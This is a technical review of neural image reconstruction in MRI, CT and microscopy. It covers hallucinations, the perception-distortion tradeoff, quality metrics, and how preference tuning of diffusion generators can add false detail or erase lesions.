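# When pleasing outputs conflict with faithful outputs in scientific and medical image generation

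## How scientific images are made and judged

Software computes most of the images that modern medicine and science rely on. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, computed tomography (CT) scanners and fluorescence microscopes record signals, and a program turns those signals into images. Neural networks now do a growing share of this work. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), all staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writing in their own name, report that over 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices are on the American market, mostly for radiology. Some of these devices interpret images, and others produce or enhance them.

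Such networks remove noise, sharpen detail, shorten scans and even produce a kind of scan that nobody took. They are very good at making images that look right, but those images may not accurately show the patient, cell or galaxy in front of the instrument. Three properties therefore need separate names. Fidelity is how closely an output matches the object actually imaged, including the details that matter for the task. Perceptual quality, or realism, is the degree to which outputs are statistically indistinguishable from real images, whatever they show. Human preference is how much people like an output. For example, a sharp, genuine scan of the wrong patient is realistic, and a radiologist might like it, but it lacks fidelity to the patient being examined.

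### What a measurement leaves open

An imaging instrument does not record the object itself. It records a limited set of numbers that depend on the object, and the standard model of this is

*y* = *Ax* + noise

Here *x* is the object as a list of pixel values, *A* represents the physics of the instrument, and *y* is the recorded data. Often *y* contains fewer numbers than *x*, because time, cost or power limits how much data the instrument can collect. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) takes this as its basic case.

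Suppose an instrument measures only the average of two pixels, without noise, and the reading is 5. The images (5,5), (0,10) and (10,0) all fit, as does anything in between. Shifting brightness from one pixel to the other doesn't change the average, so the reading can't reveal the shift. Changes that leave the data the same make up the null space of *A*, and *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes them as "invisible" to the imaging system. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls the images that fit a given measurement its feasible set. Noise makes the set larger, since a true average of 4.9 might also have produced a reading of 5.

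The measurement can't determine which answer is right, so the program has to rely on a prior, which is what it assumes or has learned about typical images. If past images of this sort show mostly smooth tissue, (5,5) is the sensible answer. If they show isolated bright spots on a dark background, as pictures of stars do, then (0,10) and (10,0) are both more likely than (5,5), though the prior gives no reason to prefer one of them over the other.

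Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the usual compromise as a search for the image that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*y* − *Ax*‖² + *λΨ*(*x*)

The first term measures data consistency, the agreement between the image and the recorded data. The second is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less plausible under the prior, and *λ* sets its weight. In older methods an expert writes *Ψ* by hand, for instance by assuming that a few large coefficients can describe most of the image after a suitable transform. A neural network instead learns its prior from training examples. The learned prior captures far more of what real anatomy looks like, but nobody can read it as a formula, which makes it harder to validate in the clinic. Both kinds of prior contain knowledge about other patients, and Delfino and colleagues note that AI by itself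 cannot add information about the patient being imaged.

### Fast MRI, low-dose CT and dim microscopy

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image, on a grid called k-space. A Fourier transform then turns the full grid into a picture. Filling the grid is slow, and patients have to lie still throughout. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem for children and for people who are critically ill or claustrophobic.

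Accelerated MRI collects only 1/*R* of the samples on the grid, where *R* is the acceleration factor, so a fourfold acceleration skips three quarters of them. A plain Fourier transform of the remaining samples gives an image in which copies of the anatomy overlap. Parallel imaging, the first widely used remedy, separates the copies by comparing the signals from several receiver coils. Compressed sensing adds a hand-written prior. Newer systems use neural networks trained on fully sampled scans to fill in the missing data, and *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025) reports that they cut scan time by up to 53% without loss of diagnostic quality.

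In reduced-dose CT, noise is a bigger problem than missing data. X-rays carry a long-term radiation risk, so clinics try to keep the dose as low as reasonably achievable. A lower dose means fewer X-ray photons, which makes random fluctuations, known as quantum noise, larger relative to the signal. *RDDM* (2026) describes how this noise makes subtle anatomical structures harder to see. A liver lesion only slightly darker than the tissue around it, for example, can easily be missed. Filtered back projection was for years the dominant way to compute a CT image, mainly because it is quick. Iterative reconstruction came later and lowers the noise but changes its texture, and according to *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, readers have called the results "blotchy" or "plastic". The major manufacturers now sell scanners with deep-learning reconstruction. *Artificial intelligence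 in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* explains that these networks learn from high-quality images how to produce less noisy ones from raw data.

*Image Restoration*, by Li, Zhu and colleagues, describes fluorescence microscopy with the same equation. Here *A* is the blur of the optics, and much of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. Brighter light would reduce the noise, but it damages living cells and fades the dyes. Laboratories therefore photograph some samples in both dim and bright light, and train a network to turn the dim image into the bright one.

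### Four uses and what "faithful" means in each

Reconstruction computes an image of a particular object from incomplete or noisy measurements, as in the accelerated and low-dose scans above. A medical reconstruction is faithful if it matches the patient's body as it was during the scan, so an invented nodule is an error however natural it looks.

Super-resolution adds finer detail to a finished but coarse image. If each coarse pixel is roughly the average of several fine ones, the two-pixel problem recurs at every coarse pixel. The added detail is faithful if it exists in the object. Delfino and colleagues illustrate the risk with a photograph that they shrank by a factor of four and then enlarged again. Conventional interpolation produced an obviously low-resolution picture. The neural network EnhanceNet produced a much sharper one, but it distorted the stripes and altered the grass.

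Translation turns one type of scan into another. For example, it can turn an MRI scan into a CT scan for planning radiotherapy, or a scan taken without contrast agent into one that looks as if the patient had received it. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation* (Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues, 2024) defines translation as showing the same content with a different appearance. The patient benefits when the original scan is quicker, cheaper or less harmful than the one it replaces. A translation is faithful if it matches what a real scan of the second type would have shown in the same patient.

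Generating a positron emission tomography (PET) image from a CT scan can be difficult. PET shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, whereas CT shows anatomy, which does not fully determine uptake. In *MedicalDPO*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) generated 20 PET images from each CT slice they used. Some placed the regions of high uptake well, and others put them in the wrong spot or missed them. Strictly speaking, this is synthesis, since nobody measured the uptake shown in the images.

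In the synthesis of training images, a generator receives a label, such as "chest X-ray with pneumonia", and produces a scan that depicts no real patient. Developers then add the scan to the data for training another program. The disease named in the label should be recognisably present, and a thousand such images should vary as real patients do. An invented nodule, which would be an error in reconstruction, may be what the developer requested. *M3-Score* (2026) evaluates generated radiology images separately for fidelity, coverage of the real variety and memorization, because a generator that copies its training scans would look excellent if judged on fidelity alone.

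### Hallucinations that a check can catch, and others

A hallucination is a false structure that looks plausible, or the plausible-looking absence of a real one. Gottschling and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour that appears in the reconstruction but not in the original, which is a false positive. A false negative is a real detail that the method has washed out. Ordinary blur is not a hallucination. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses the word only for meaningful image content that the reconstruction procedure introduced or amplified and that the measurement does not justify.

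*HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by whether they agree with the measurement. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts it. If the instrument read 5 and the program outputs (10,10), anyone with the raw data can apply *A* to the output, get 10, and see the mismatch. An extrinsic hallucination agrees with the measurement but is still false. If the true image is (0,10) and the output is (10,0), the average is 5, so the output passes the check even though the bright spot is in the wrong place. Detecting this error requires the true image or outside knowledge of the subject.

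Data consistency therefore guarantees less than the term suggests. Bhadra and colleagues formally defined hallucination for linear imaging systems and split every image into a part that the data determine stably and a part that only the prior can supply. Forcing the image to agree with the data corrects only the first part. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can arise from the ill-posed problem itself, not just from a badly built network.

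They also point out that the boundary depends on how the image is used, because a feature that would ruin a quantitative analysis may still help a diagnosis. Experts also find the boundary hard to judge. When Kim and colleagues had two experts mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scores

If the true image is available, a full-reference score compares the output with it. *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) sets out the usual definitions for CT. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. If the true image has two pixels with values (0,10), the output (5,5) has an MSE of 25 and the output (10,0) has an MSE of 100.

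Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale on which higher is better:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*L*² / MSE)

*L* is the range of possible pixel values. With a range of 10, the two outputs get about 6 decibels and 0 decibels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two images:

SSIM = [(2*ab* + *C*₁)(2*c* + *C*₂)] / [(*a*² + *b*² + *C*₁)(*s*² + *t*² + *C*₂)]

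In this formula, *a* and *b* are the average brightness of the two windows, *s*² and *t*² are their variances, and *c* is their covariance, which is positive when both get brighter in the same places. The small constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ prevent division by zero. The index runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement. With the two pixels as a single window, (5,5) scores about 0, and (10,0) scores about −1 because its light and dark pixels are swapped.

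All three scores rank the flat grey guess above the bold wrong one. That ranking is defensible, but it rewards blur. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that beyond a certain point a program can lower its measured error only by giving up realism. The scores are still widely used. Dohmen and colleagues cite a review in which 84% of the studies that synthesised MRI scans used SSIM and 61% used PSNR.

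*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) warns that whole-image scores may miss local hallucinations because small details barely affect an average over the whole picture. A 60-pixel lesion, for example, makes up less than a thousandth of a 256 by 256 image. Kim and colleagues tested this by planting hallucinations in reconstructed brain scans. On a measure where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect detection, PSNR scored 0.59 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.51 for extrinsic ones, while SSIM scored 0.52 and 0.40.

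No-reference scores, such as the common NIQE and BRISQUE, are useful when there is no true image to compare with. These two measure how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, so they estimate realism rather than faithfulness. In an extreme case described by Blau and Michaeli, a program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality.

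People can judge the images instead. In the simplest method, radiologists grade each image from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and the average is its mean opinion score. In task-based assessment, readers use the images for a task, such as finding lesions, and investigators compare their answers with a reference standard. Delfino and colleagues regard this as particularly relevant to medicine because doctors order scans to answer questions. They concede that it takes a lot of labour and that success at one task may not carry over to another.

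They also added a simulated lesion to a real brain scan, then reconstructed the scan with a conventional method and with a neural network. The lesion was visible in both reconstructions at fourfold acceleration and in neither at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it. The network's eightfold image had lost no more than the conventional one, but it looked fit for diagnosis and so gave no visible warning. Its pixel error was even lower than that of the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. One constructed case cannot show how often this happens.

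### Training on preferences

Developers can also use judgements of this kind to train the generator. This technique, called preference tuning, came to images from language models. According to *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), developers originally trained a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjusted the generator so that its outputs earned a higher reward. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the generator directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

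For everyday pictures, "preferred" usually means attractive or close to the text prompt. In medical work, the criterion varies more. *FairGen* (2026) tunes a generator of synthetic medical images on physicians' preferences. Zhang and colleagues also use DPO, but a program, rather than a person, ranks their PET images by closeness to the patient's real PET scan.

Researchers disagree about how much appearance should count in training programs that produce scientific images. Some would leave it out of the training objective altogether, because a program can earn any reward for looking good by adding detail that is not there. Others think an expert's preferences carry medical knowledge, so tuning on them makes images more accurate as well as more pleasing. A third group would train programs for fidelity directly, by checking their output against the true image or the raw measurements. Still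 others doubt that a single image is ever enough when many fit the data, and would show the reader several.

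## Why realistic images cost accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a tradeoff between low error and realism, and the case for keeping appearance out of the training objective starts from this result. Later work calculated that realism can leave the squared error almost unchanged or as much as double it.

### The perception-distortion function

Let *X* be the true image, *Y* the measurement and *X̂* the program's output. The program's only input is *Y*, though it may also use random numbers to compute *X̂*. Blau and Michaeli define distortion as E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)], where E is the average over many images and Δ is any score that is zero when the output equals the true image and positive when they differ. Squared error and 1 − SSIM are two such scores.

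"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" defines perceptual quality as *d*(*p*_X, *p*_X̂), a distance between the distribution of real images and the distribution of outputs, where zero is perfect. The definition comes from a guessing game in which an observer sees one image, equally likely to be real or computed, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½*d*_TV, where *d*_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1 when the distributions never overlap and 0 when they coincide, in which case the observer can do no better than chance.

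The perception-distortion function combines the two definitions:

*P*(*D*) = min *d*(*p*_X, *p*_X̂), subject to E[Δ(*X*, *X̂*)] ≤ *D*

The perception-distortion function gives the smallest departure from realism that any program can reach while keeping its average error at or below *D*. The function never rises as *D* grows, because a looser limit on error still admits every program that met the tighter one. For most of the usual measures of realism it is also convex, so a program with nearly the lowest possible error must give up a lot of realism to reduce its error slightly, and a program with nearly perfect realism must accept a lot of extra error to become slightly more realistic.

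### Why the least-error image is blurred

If the two-pixel instrument gives an average reading of 5 and the object is always a single star, the true image is (0,10) or (10,0), with equal probability. The grey output (5,5) always has a squared error of 25 per pixel. Picking one of the two star images gives an error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50. Training on squared error therefore leads the program to output a grey smear that matches no real image of a star.

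In general, the output with the least squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all images compatible with the measurement, weighted by their probability. This average is blurred where those images disagree about the position of an edge or the pattern of a texture.

Because squared error could be blamed for the problem, Blau and Michaeli also examined a rule that picks the single most probable image instead of averaging. They added heavy noise to a grid of handwritten digits and blank cells, then restored it both ways. The posterior mean gave blurry digits. The most-probable rule gave clean cells, but more of them came out blank as the noise increased. Each cell looked legitimate by itself, but the collection had far too many blanks to pass as real. The corresponding mistake in a medical image would be to erase a finding.

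They then proved that changing the distortion measure does not remove the conflict. A measure may favour realistic outputs in one problem. But if only one program achieves the lowest error, some arbitrarily small change to the problem will always make the lowest-error outputs unrealistic. If several programs tie for the lowest error, at least one of them produces unrealistic outputs.

This claim is weaker than "every measure conflicts with realism in every problem", so some measures may conflict with realism less than others. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution programs on photographs using six distortion measures. No program combined very low error with very high realism on any of the six, but the conflict was milder for measures that capture similarity of content.

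### The price in squared error

A program can produce perfectly realistic images with no more than double the least possible mean squared error. Suppose it outputs a posterior sample, one image drawn at random from those compatible with the measurement, in proportion to their probability. The true image is, in effect, another draw from the same distribution. The average squared distance between two independent draws is twice that between a draw and the distribution's mean, and outputting the mean gives the least possible error. The posterior sample is perfectly realistic and has exactly double that error, a loss of about 3 decibels in PSNR.

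Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price. They measure realism with the Wasserstein-2 distance. To compute it, one pairs real images with outputs so that the average squared difference between partners is as small as possible, then takes the square root. The least error possible at realism level *P* is

*D*(*P*) = *D*\* + (max(*P*\* − *P*, 0))²

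*P* is the largest Wasserstein-2 distance from real images that the user will tolerate, so *P* = 0 means the images must be perfectly realistic. *D*\* is the error of the posterior mean, the lowest any program can reach. *P*\* is the distance between the distributions of posterior means and real images, roughly how unrealistic the blurred images are. If the user tolerates *P*\* or more, the second term is zero and the posterior mean is the best choice.

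The formula follows from two steps. First, the squared error of any output is the sum of the unavoidable error *D*\* and the squared distance between the output and the posterior mean. Second, to bring its outputs within *P* of real images, a program has to move their distribution at least *P*\* − *P* away from that of the posterior means. Moving in a straight line achieves this minimum distance, and the added error is the square of that distance.

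A case with a single number instead of an image shows how this works. Let *X* have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let *Y* be *X* plus independent normal noise, also of variance 1. Three estimates are worth comparing:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the outputs (true values: 1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, *Y*/2 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| Best realistic estimate, *Y*/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
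| Posterior sample, *Y*/2 plus fresh noise of variance ½ | 1 | 1.00 |

The posterior mean pulls every value towards zero, so its outputs vary too little. This effect is the single-number equivalent of blur in an image. Dividing *Y* by √2 instead of 2 gives outputs with the same distribution as the true values. The error is then 1 − 2/√2 + 1 = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

The formula gives the same answer. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so *P*\* = 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Then *D*(0) = 0.50 + 0.293² = 0.50 + 0.086 = 0.586. Perfect realism raises the error by 17% here, far less than the maximum of 100%. Because the added error grows with the square of the reduction in the realism gap, halving the gap adds only a quarter as much error, for a total of 0.521.

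Realism also reduces accuracy more when the data are noisier and the program has to guess more. In the same calculation, perfect realism raises the mean squared error by about 0.25% when the noise variance is 0.01, and by about 52% when it is 9.

Many recent restoration programs draw posterior samples, but Freirich and colleagues conclude that this often adds more error than realism requires. Sampling is the best realistic strategy when the measurement determines one part of the image exactly and gives no information about the rest. The two-pixel star is such a case, because the reading fixes the sum of the pixels but not their difference, and its error doubled from 25 to 50. Accelerated MRI is closer to this case than a noisy photograph is, because the scanner records some spatial frequencies and skips others. In real anatomy, however, the recorded frequencies help predict the missing ones.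 In image compression, perfect realism at a fixed file size also exactly doubles the lowest achievable squared error, unless the encoder and decoder share a source of random numbers, according to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026).

### Realism and uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, approach the conflict through the spread of a program's errors. Their measure is entropy power,

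*N* = (1/2π*e*) *e*^(2*h*/*d*)

where *h* is the entropy, a measure of how widely a random quantity scatters, and *d* is now the number of pixels. For a single normally distributed number, *N* is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is *N*(*X*|*Y*), the spread that remains in the true image once the measurement is known. In the example above it is 0.50.

They also use a stricter standard of realism. Their observer sees the measurement next to the image, so the outputs have to match real images for each measurement, not just as a collection. Only the posterior sample meets this standard. The estimate *Y*/√2 fails because it is one fixed number once *Y* is known, while the true value still varies around *Y*/2.

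Cohen and colleagues prove that when outputs are perfectly realistic in this sense, the uncertainty of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For a given measurement, a perfectly realistic output has the same distribution as the true image and is independent of it, because the program has no other information about the object. The error is the difference between the two. By the entropy power inequality, a standard result, the entropy power of this difference is at least the sum of the two images' entropy powers. Both equal *N*(*X*|*Y*), so the error has an uncertainty of at least 2*N*(*X*|*Y*). For normal distributions it is exactly double, which is why the posterior sample in the table has an error of 1.00. As the realism requirement loosens, the factor in their lower bound falls from 2 towards 1.

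The older tradeoff comes out in one further step. For a given variance, the normal distribution has the most entropy, so the average squared error per pixel of an unbiased program can never be lower than the entropy power of its errors. If *U*(*P*) is the least uncertainty possible at realism level *P*, and *D*(*P*) is now the least error per pixel under their stricter standard, then

*D*(*P*) ≥ *U*(*P*)

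Demanding more realism raises *U*(*P*), which raises the lower bound on the squared error. The actual error may be far above this bound, though. A quantity that can take only two exact values has zero entropy power, so the bound for the two-pixel star is zero, even though the realistic guess doubles the error.

A second reservation is that Cohen and colleagues use "hallucination" almost interchangeably with uncertainty. Entropy power grows with any scattered error, including small pixel errors, which *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* does not automatically count as hallucinations. The proof shows that realistic outputs must be less certain. It is reasonable to expect some of that uncertainty to appear as false structures, but the theorem does not measure them.

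Cohen and colleagues' experiments support the general pattern, since no program they tested on super-resolution or filling in missing regions combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. The tests are less exact than the theory. Entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound instead in their main results, and they judged quality with no-reference scores, which are computed without the measurement.

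### Choosing a point on the curve

Until recently, developers usually fixed the balance between error and realism during training. Freirich and colleagues showed that this isn't necessary for squared error. If one program gives the posterior mean and another gives the best perfectly realistic image, a weighted average of their outputs is optimal at every balance in between. They tried this with two existing super-resolution networks, EDSR for low error and ESRGAN for realism. One blend had almost the same error as the older SRGAN network (18.15 against 18.09) and came closer to the statistics of real photographs.

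Newer methods need only one trained model. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, use a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. They scale the random noise that the model adds during this process, and prove that this scaling is optimal when the possible images for each measurement follow a normal distribution.

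In *Flow Map Denoisers*, Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra (2026) trained a network with an adjustable setting called the lookahead. The network outputs the posterior mean at the lowest setting and turns the noisy input into a realistic image, without adding randomness, at the highest. They proved that the lookahead follows the optimal curve exactly when the true images have a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, and they found a similar, mostly smooth path on photographs. For animal faces with 90% of the pixels missing, raising the lookahead from its lowest to its highest value reduced PSNR from 24.99 to 23.23 decibels but improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common estimate of how far a set of outputs is from a set of real images, from 13.49 to 9.11. The path was less orderly when the missing pixels formed one solid block.

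*Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first searches for the most probable image, which approximates the posterior mean when one explanation dominates. The method then adds noise to that image and removes it by posterior sampling. The user chooses how much noise to add, and more noise should make the result more realistic. In fourfold super-resolution of everyday photographs, adding a large amount of noise improved FID from 107.57 to 87.20 but lowered PSNR by about half a decibel. When the same amount was used in filling in missing pixels, both scores got worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to low measurement noise, which leaves few plausible images and so reduces the conflict between accuracy and realism. That explains why there was little realism to gain but not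 why realism fell, which suggests that the sampler itself is imperfect and that the method fell short of the best achievable tradeoff between accuracy and realism.

In microscopy, *BEACON* (Ray and Jug, 2026) uses one model to produce either a realistic image of a specimen or a low-error one. Each image the model generates is sharp and realistic, and the mean of many such images of the same specimen approximates the least-error image. Across ten fluorescence datasets, the method had the best median rank for balance between realism and accuracy. The ranking depends on a score that penalises imbalance, and Ray and Jug acknowledge that this score can get worse when one measure improves. One of their two realism measures, LPIPS, compares each output with the true image, so under Blau and Michaeli's definitions it measures distortion.

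A user who can adjust the balance between accuracy and realism still has to know where to set it. In *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026), a steering value runs from 0, for the closest match to the true image, to 1. Realism scores peak near 0.6, where the recommended range ends. At 0.9, the added details still look plausible but depart from the true structure. The developers could find that limit because they had the true images. A hospital has no true image to compare with a new scan, and a limit derived from photographs may not suit medical scans. *Residual Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also offers several operating points and notes that invented detail is undesirable in medical imaging, which is a reason to stay near the low-error end.

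### What the averages leave out

A low-error image can still hide a lesion. Suppose that 100 patients produce the same measurement, and ten of them have a lesion 10 units brighter than the surrounding tissue. The posterior mean is the same for all 100: a spot 1 unit brighter than its surroundings, which a reader could easily miss. If the program instead draws a posterior sample for each patient, about ten images will show a bright lesion, but the measurement can't be used to tell which patients have one. On average, nine healthy patients will be shown with a lesion, and nine of the ten real lesions will be missing from the images.

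The average squared error at that spot is 9 for the posterior mean and 18 for the samples, as the theory predicts. A reader who overlooks the faint spot in the posterior mean misses all ten lesions, while a reader of the sampled images misses nine and also sees nine false alarms. Choosing the most probable image would remove the spot altogether but raise the error only from 9 to 10, so images with similar average error can differ in whether they show the finding that matters at all.

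Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) added the reader's task, classification, to the theory in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*. They proved that restoring an image can never reduce the lowest error rate that an ideal classifier could reach from the raw measurement. In the example, nothing in the data separates the ten patients from the other ninety, so no processing can separate them. They also showed that for a fixed classifier, such as a detection program trained on clear scans, the error rate, the distortion and the departure from realism cannot all be minimal at once. The best image for finding disease may therefore be neither the least distorted nor the most realistic. When the way the instrument degrades the image is known, they recommend classifying the degraded data directly.

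*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* points out that the correctly restored bulk of an image dominates distances between distributions, which are used to score realism, just as it dominates whole-image error scores. This can give a false impression of accuracy. A program may therefore achieve an excellent tradeoff between realism and average error and still invent or erase a small structure. The theorems apply to averages over all images, so they guarantee nothing about a particular patient's image.

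Realism in these theorems is also different from what people like. It is judged by an ideal observer who knows both distributions perfectly, and Blau and Michaeli acknowledge that researchers have not settled which distance best matches human perception. In practice, the training set supplies the real images. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) warns that training for realism rewards resemblance to those images, so it can add plausible texture that the scanner never acquired.

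People's preferences can conflict with realism. If 5% of real scans are blurred because the patient moved, a perfectly realistic program has to produce such scans 5% of the time, though most radiologists would presumably rather see none. A program that learns from their preferences could become less realistic as its images become more popular. The theorems don't cover this kind of appeal, so we need experiments to find out whether pursuing it reduces accuracy.

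## The case that tuning for visual appeal adds false detail

Critics of preference tuning argue that people's tastes are a poor guide to details that a measurement doesn't determine. Tuning teaches the generator to add detail whether or not the object has it if viewers usually pick the sharper of two images, and to leave out real features if they usually pick the cleaner one. Most of the evidence comes from super-resolution of photographs, where researchers have true images for comparison and have already tuned several generators for appearance.

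### From a ranking to a changed generator

Preference tuning starts with a generator that already works. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The generator first produces several outputs for one input, which is easy for a diffusion model because each run starts from different random noise. Next, either people or a program that predicts human judgements compares the outputs. Training then makes outputs like the preferred ones more probable and outputs like the rejected ones less probable, while a penalty stops the generator from changing too much. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) notes that human comparisons are high-quality but limited in number, whereas programs can rank large numbers of images cheaply.

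Diffusion-DPO, the form of direct preference optimization made for diffusion models, needs only one loss for the final step. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, adapted it to super-resolution. Without their additions, the loss is

Loss = −E[log *σ*(−*βT* (*G*(*w*) − *G*(*l*)))]

where, for either image *x*,

*G*(*x*) = ‖*ε* − *ε*_θ‖² − ‖*ε* − *ε*_ref‖²

Here *w* is the winner and *l* the loser for the same input. To compute *G*, one adds random noise *ε* to the image. The network in training then predicts that noise as *ε*_θ, and a frozen copy of the original network predicts it as *ε*_ref. *G* is the amount by which training has raised the prediction error on that image, so it is negative if the error has fallen. A diffusion model removes noise well from images that it is likely to produce, so a low error is used as a sign of high probability, because calculating the probability directly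 would take too much computation.

The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *T* is the number of denoising steps, and *β* sets how much a given difference counts. E is the average over many pairs and noise levels.

Suppose *βT* is 100. Before training, both values of *G* are zero, *σ* is ½ and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the winner's error by 0.01 and raises the loser's by 0.01, the loss drops to 0.13. It drops to the same value if the winner's error rises by 0.01 and the loser's by 0.03, even though the generator has then become worse at both images. Developers can guard against this by keeping the original training objective alongside the new one, as Zhang and colleagues did after their CT-to-PET generator deteriorated under the preference loss alone.

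The formula does not include the true image, which can influence training only through the ranking. A judge who never sees the true image therefore gives the generator no information about it. The loss also rewards the whole winning image, including any false parts. Cai and colleagues show a pair in which the image with more overall appeal was sharper in most places but contained hallucinations in one region, where the rejected image was better. Plain Diffusion-DPO made their super-resolution models worse.

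Their remedy was to divide each image into objects and compare the objects separately. For each of 2,500 objects, specialists from a group of ten chose the best and worst of four versions, and the loss for each comparison counted only the pixels inside that object's region. Comparing whole images is a greater concern for a scan in which the important finding covers a few dozen pixels, because a viewer's preference will usually depend on the rest of the image.

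### How choosing an image changes its content

A constructed example shows how a preference for one kind of image changes what the images contain. Suppose a scan leaves a 5% chance that the patient has a small lesion, and the generator draws perfect posterior samples. A single sample then shows a lesion 5% of the time, which is the correct frequency. Now let the generator draw eight independent samples and let a judge pick one. If the judge always favours visible detail, the chosen image shows a lesion whenever at least one of the eight does. The probability of this is

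1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

so 34% of the chosen images show a lesion. If the judge favours clean images, a lesion survives only when all eight samples contain one, which happens about four times in 100 billion.

Among 1,000 patients with this measurement, 50 have a lesion. The judge who likes detail would choose an image with a lesion for about 337 patients, about 320 of whom are healthy. The judge who likes clean images would miss all 50 lesions. A data-consistency check would accept all of these images.

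Pixel error would reveal a problem with only one of the two judges. If the lesion is 10 units brighter than its surroundings, the average squared error at that spot is 9.5 for a single random sample. The error rises to 35 when the judge favours detail but falls to 5 when the judge favours clean images, so the policy that erases every lesion looks like an improvement.

Tuning builds the judge's bias into the generator. If training made the generator match the distribution of its winning images exactly, 34% of its single outputs would show a lesion, and a second round of choosing from eight would raise the figure to 96%. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the original generator limits the shift. Wu, Si and colleagues describe a common version, in which training maximises the average reward minus *β* times a measure of distance from the original. The best solution multiplies each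 image's original probability by *e*^(reward/*β*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If images with a lesion earn 2*β* more reward than the others, their odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 7.4 to 19, and 28% of outputs show a lesion. A stronger penalty would reduce both this figure and the gain in appeal.

Ranking the samples by closeness to the true image doesn't preserve the correct frequency either. For a healthy patient, the closest sample is almost always a clean one. For a patient with a lesion, the closest sample can show it only if at least one of the eight samples does, which happens 34% of the time. The top-ranked samples therefore show lesions in 1.7% of cases (5% × 34%), and a generator that imitated them would show too few. This is a small version of the blur that comes from training on squared error. When the measurement can't identify the rare cases, comparison with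 the truth favors the common answer.

These calculations assume that the judge's preferences depend at least partly on the lesion. A judge who cared only about the brightness of the background would leave the frequency at 5%. The calculations also assume a perfect generator, but real generators sometimes produce bad images. Rejecting those could improve both appearance and accuracy, so experiments are needed to determine whether that gain in accuracy outweighs the distortion caused by the judge's preferences.

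### Rewards with and without the true photograph

In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used rankings by automatic scores to tune two super-resolution generators, one built on Stable Diffusion 2 with 0.8 billion parameters and one built on FLUX with 12 billion. The generators produced up to 64 outputs for each of 30,000 degraded photographs.

Nine scores ranked the outputs. Three were full-reference scores, including LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look. The other six were no-reference scores, such as MUSIQ and Q-Align. Wu, Sun and colleagues left out PSNR and SSIM because they consider them poor measures of perceptual quality. They rescaled each score so that the worst output for a photograph got 0 and the best got 1, then combined them:

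*R* = ½ × (average full-reference score) + ½ × (average no-reference score)

For the smaller generator, they paired each of the best 8 of 32 outputs with each of the worst 8, giving 64 possible pairs per photograph. For the larger one, they used the best 4 and worst 4 of 64, giving 16 pairs. They trained with a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss that gave more weight to pairs with a bigger difference in reward.

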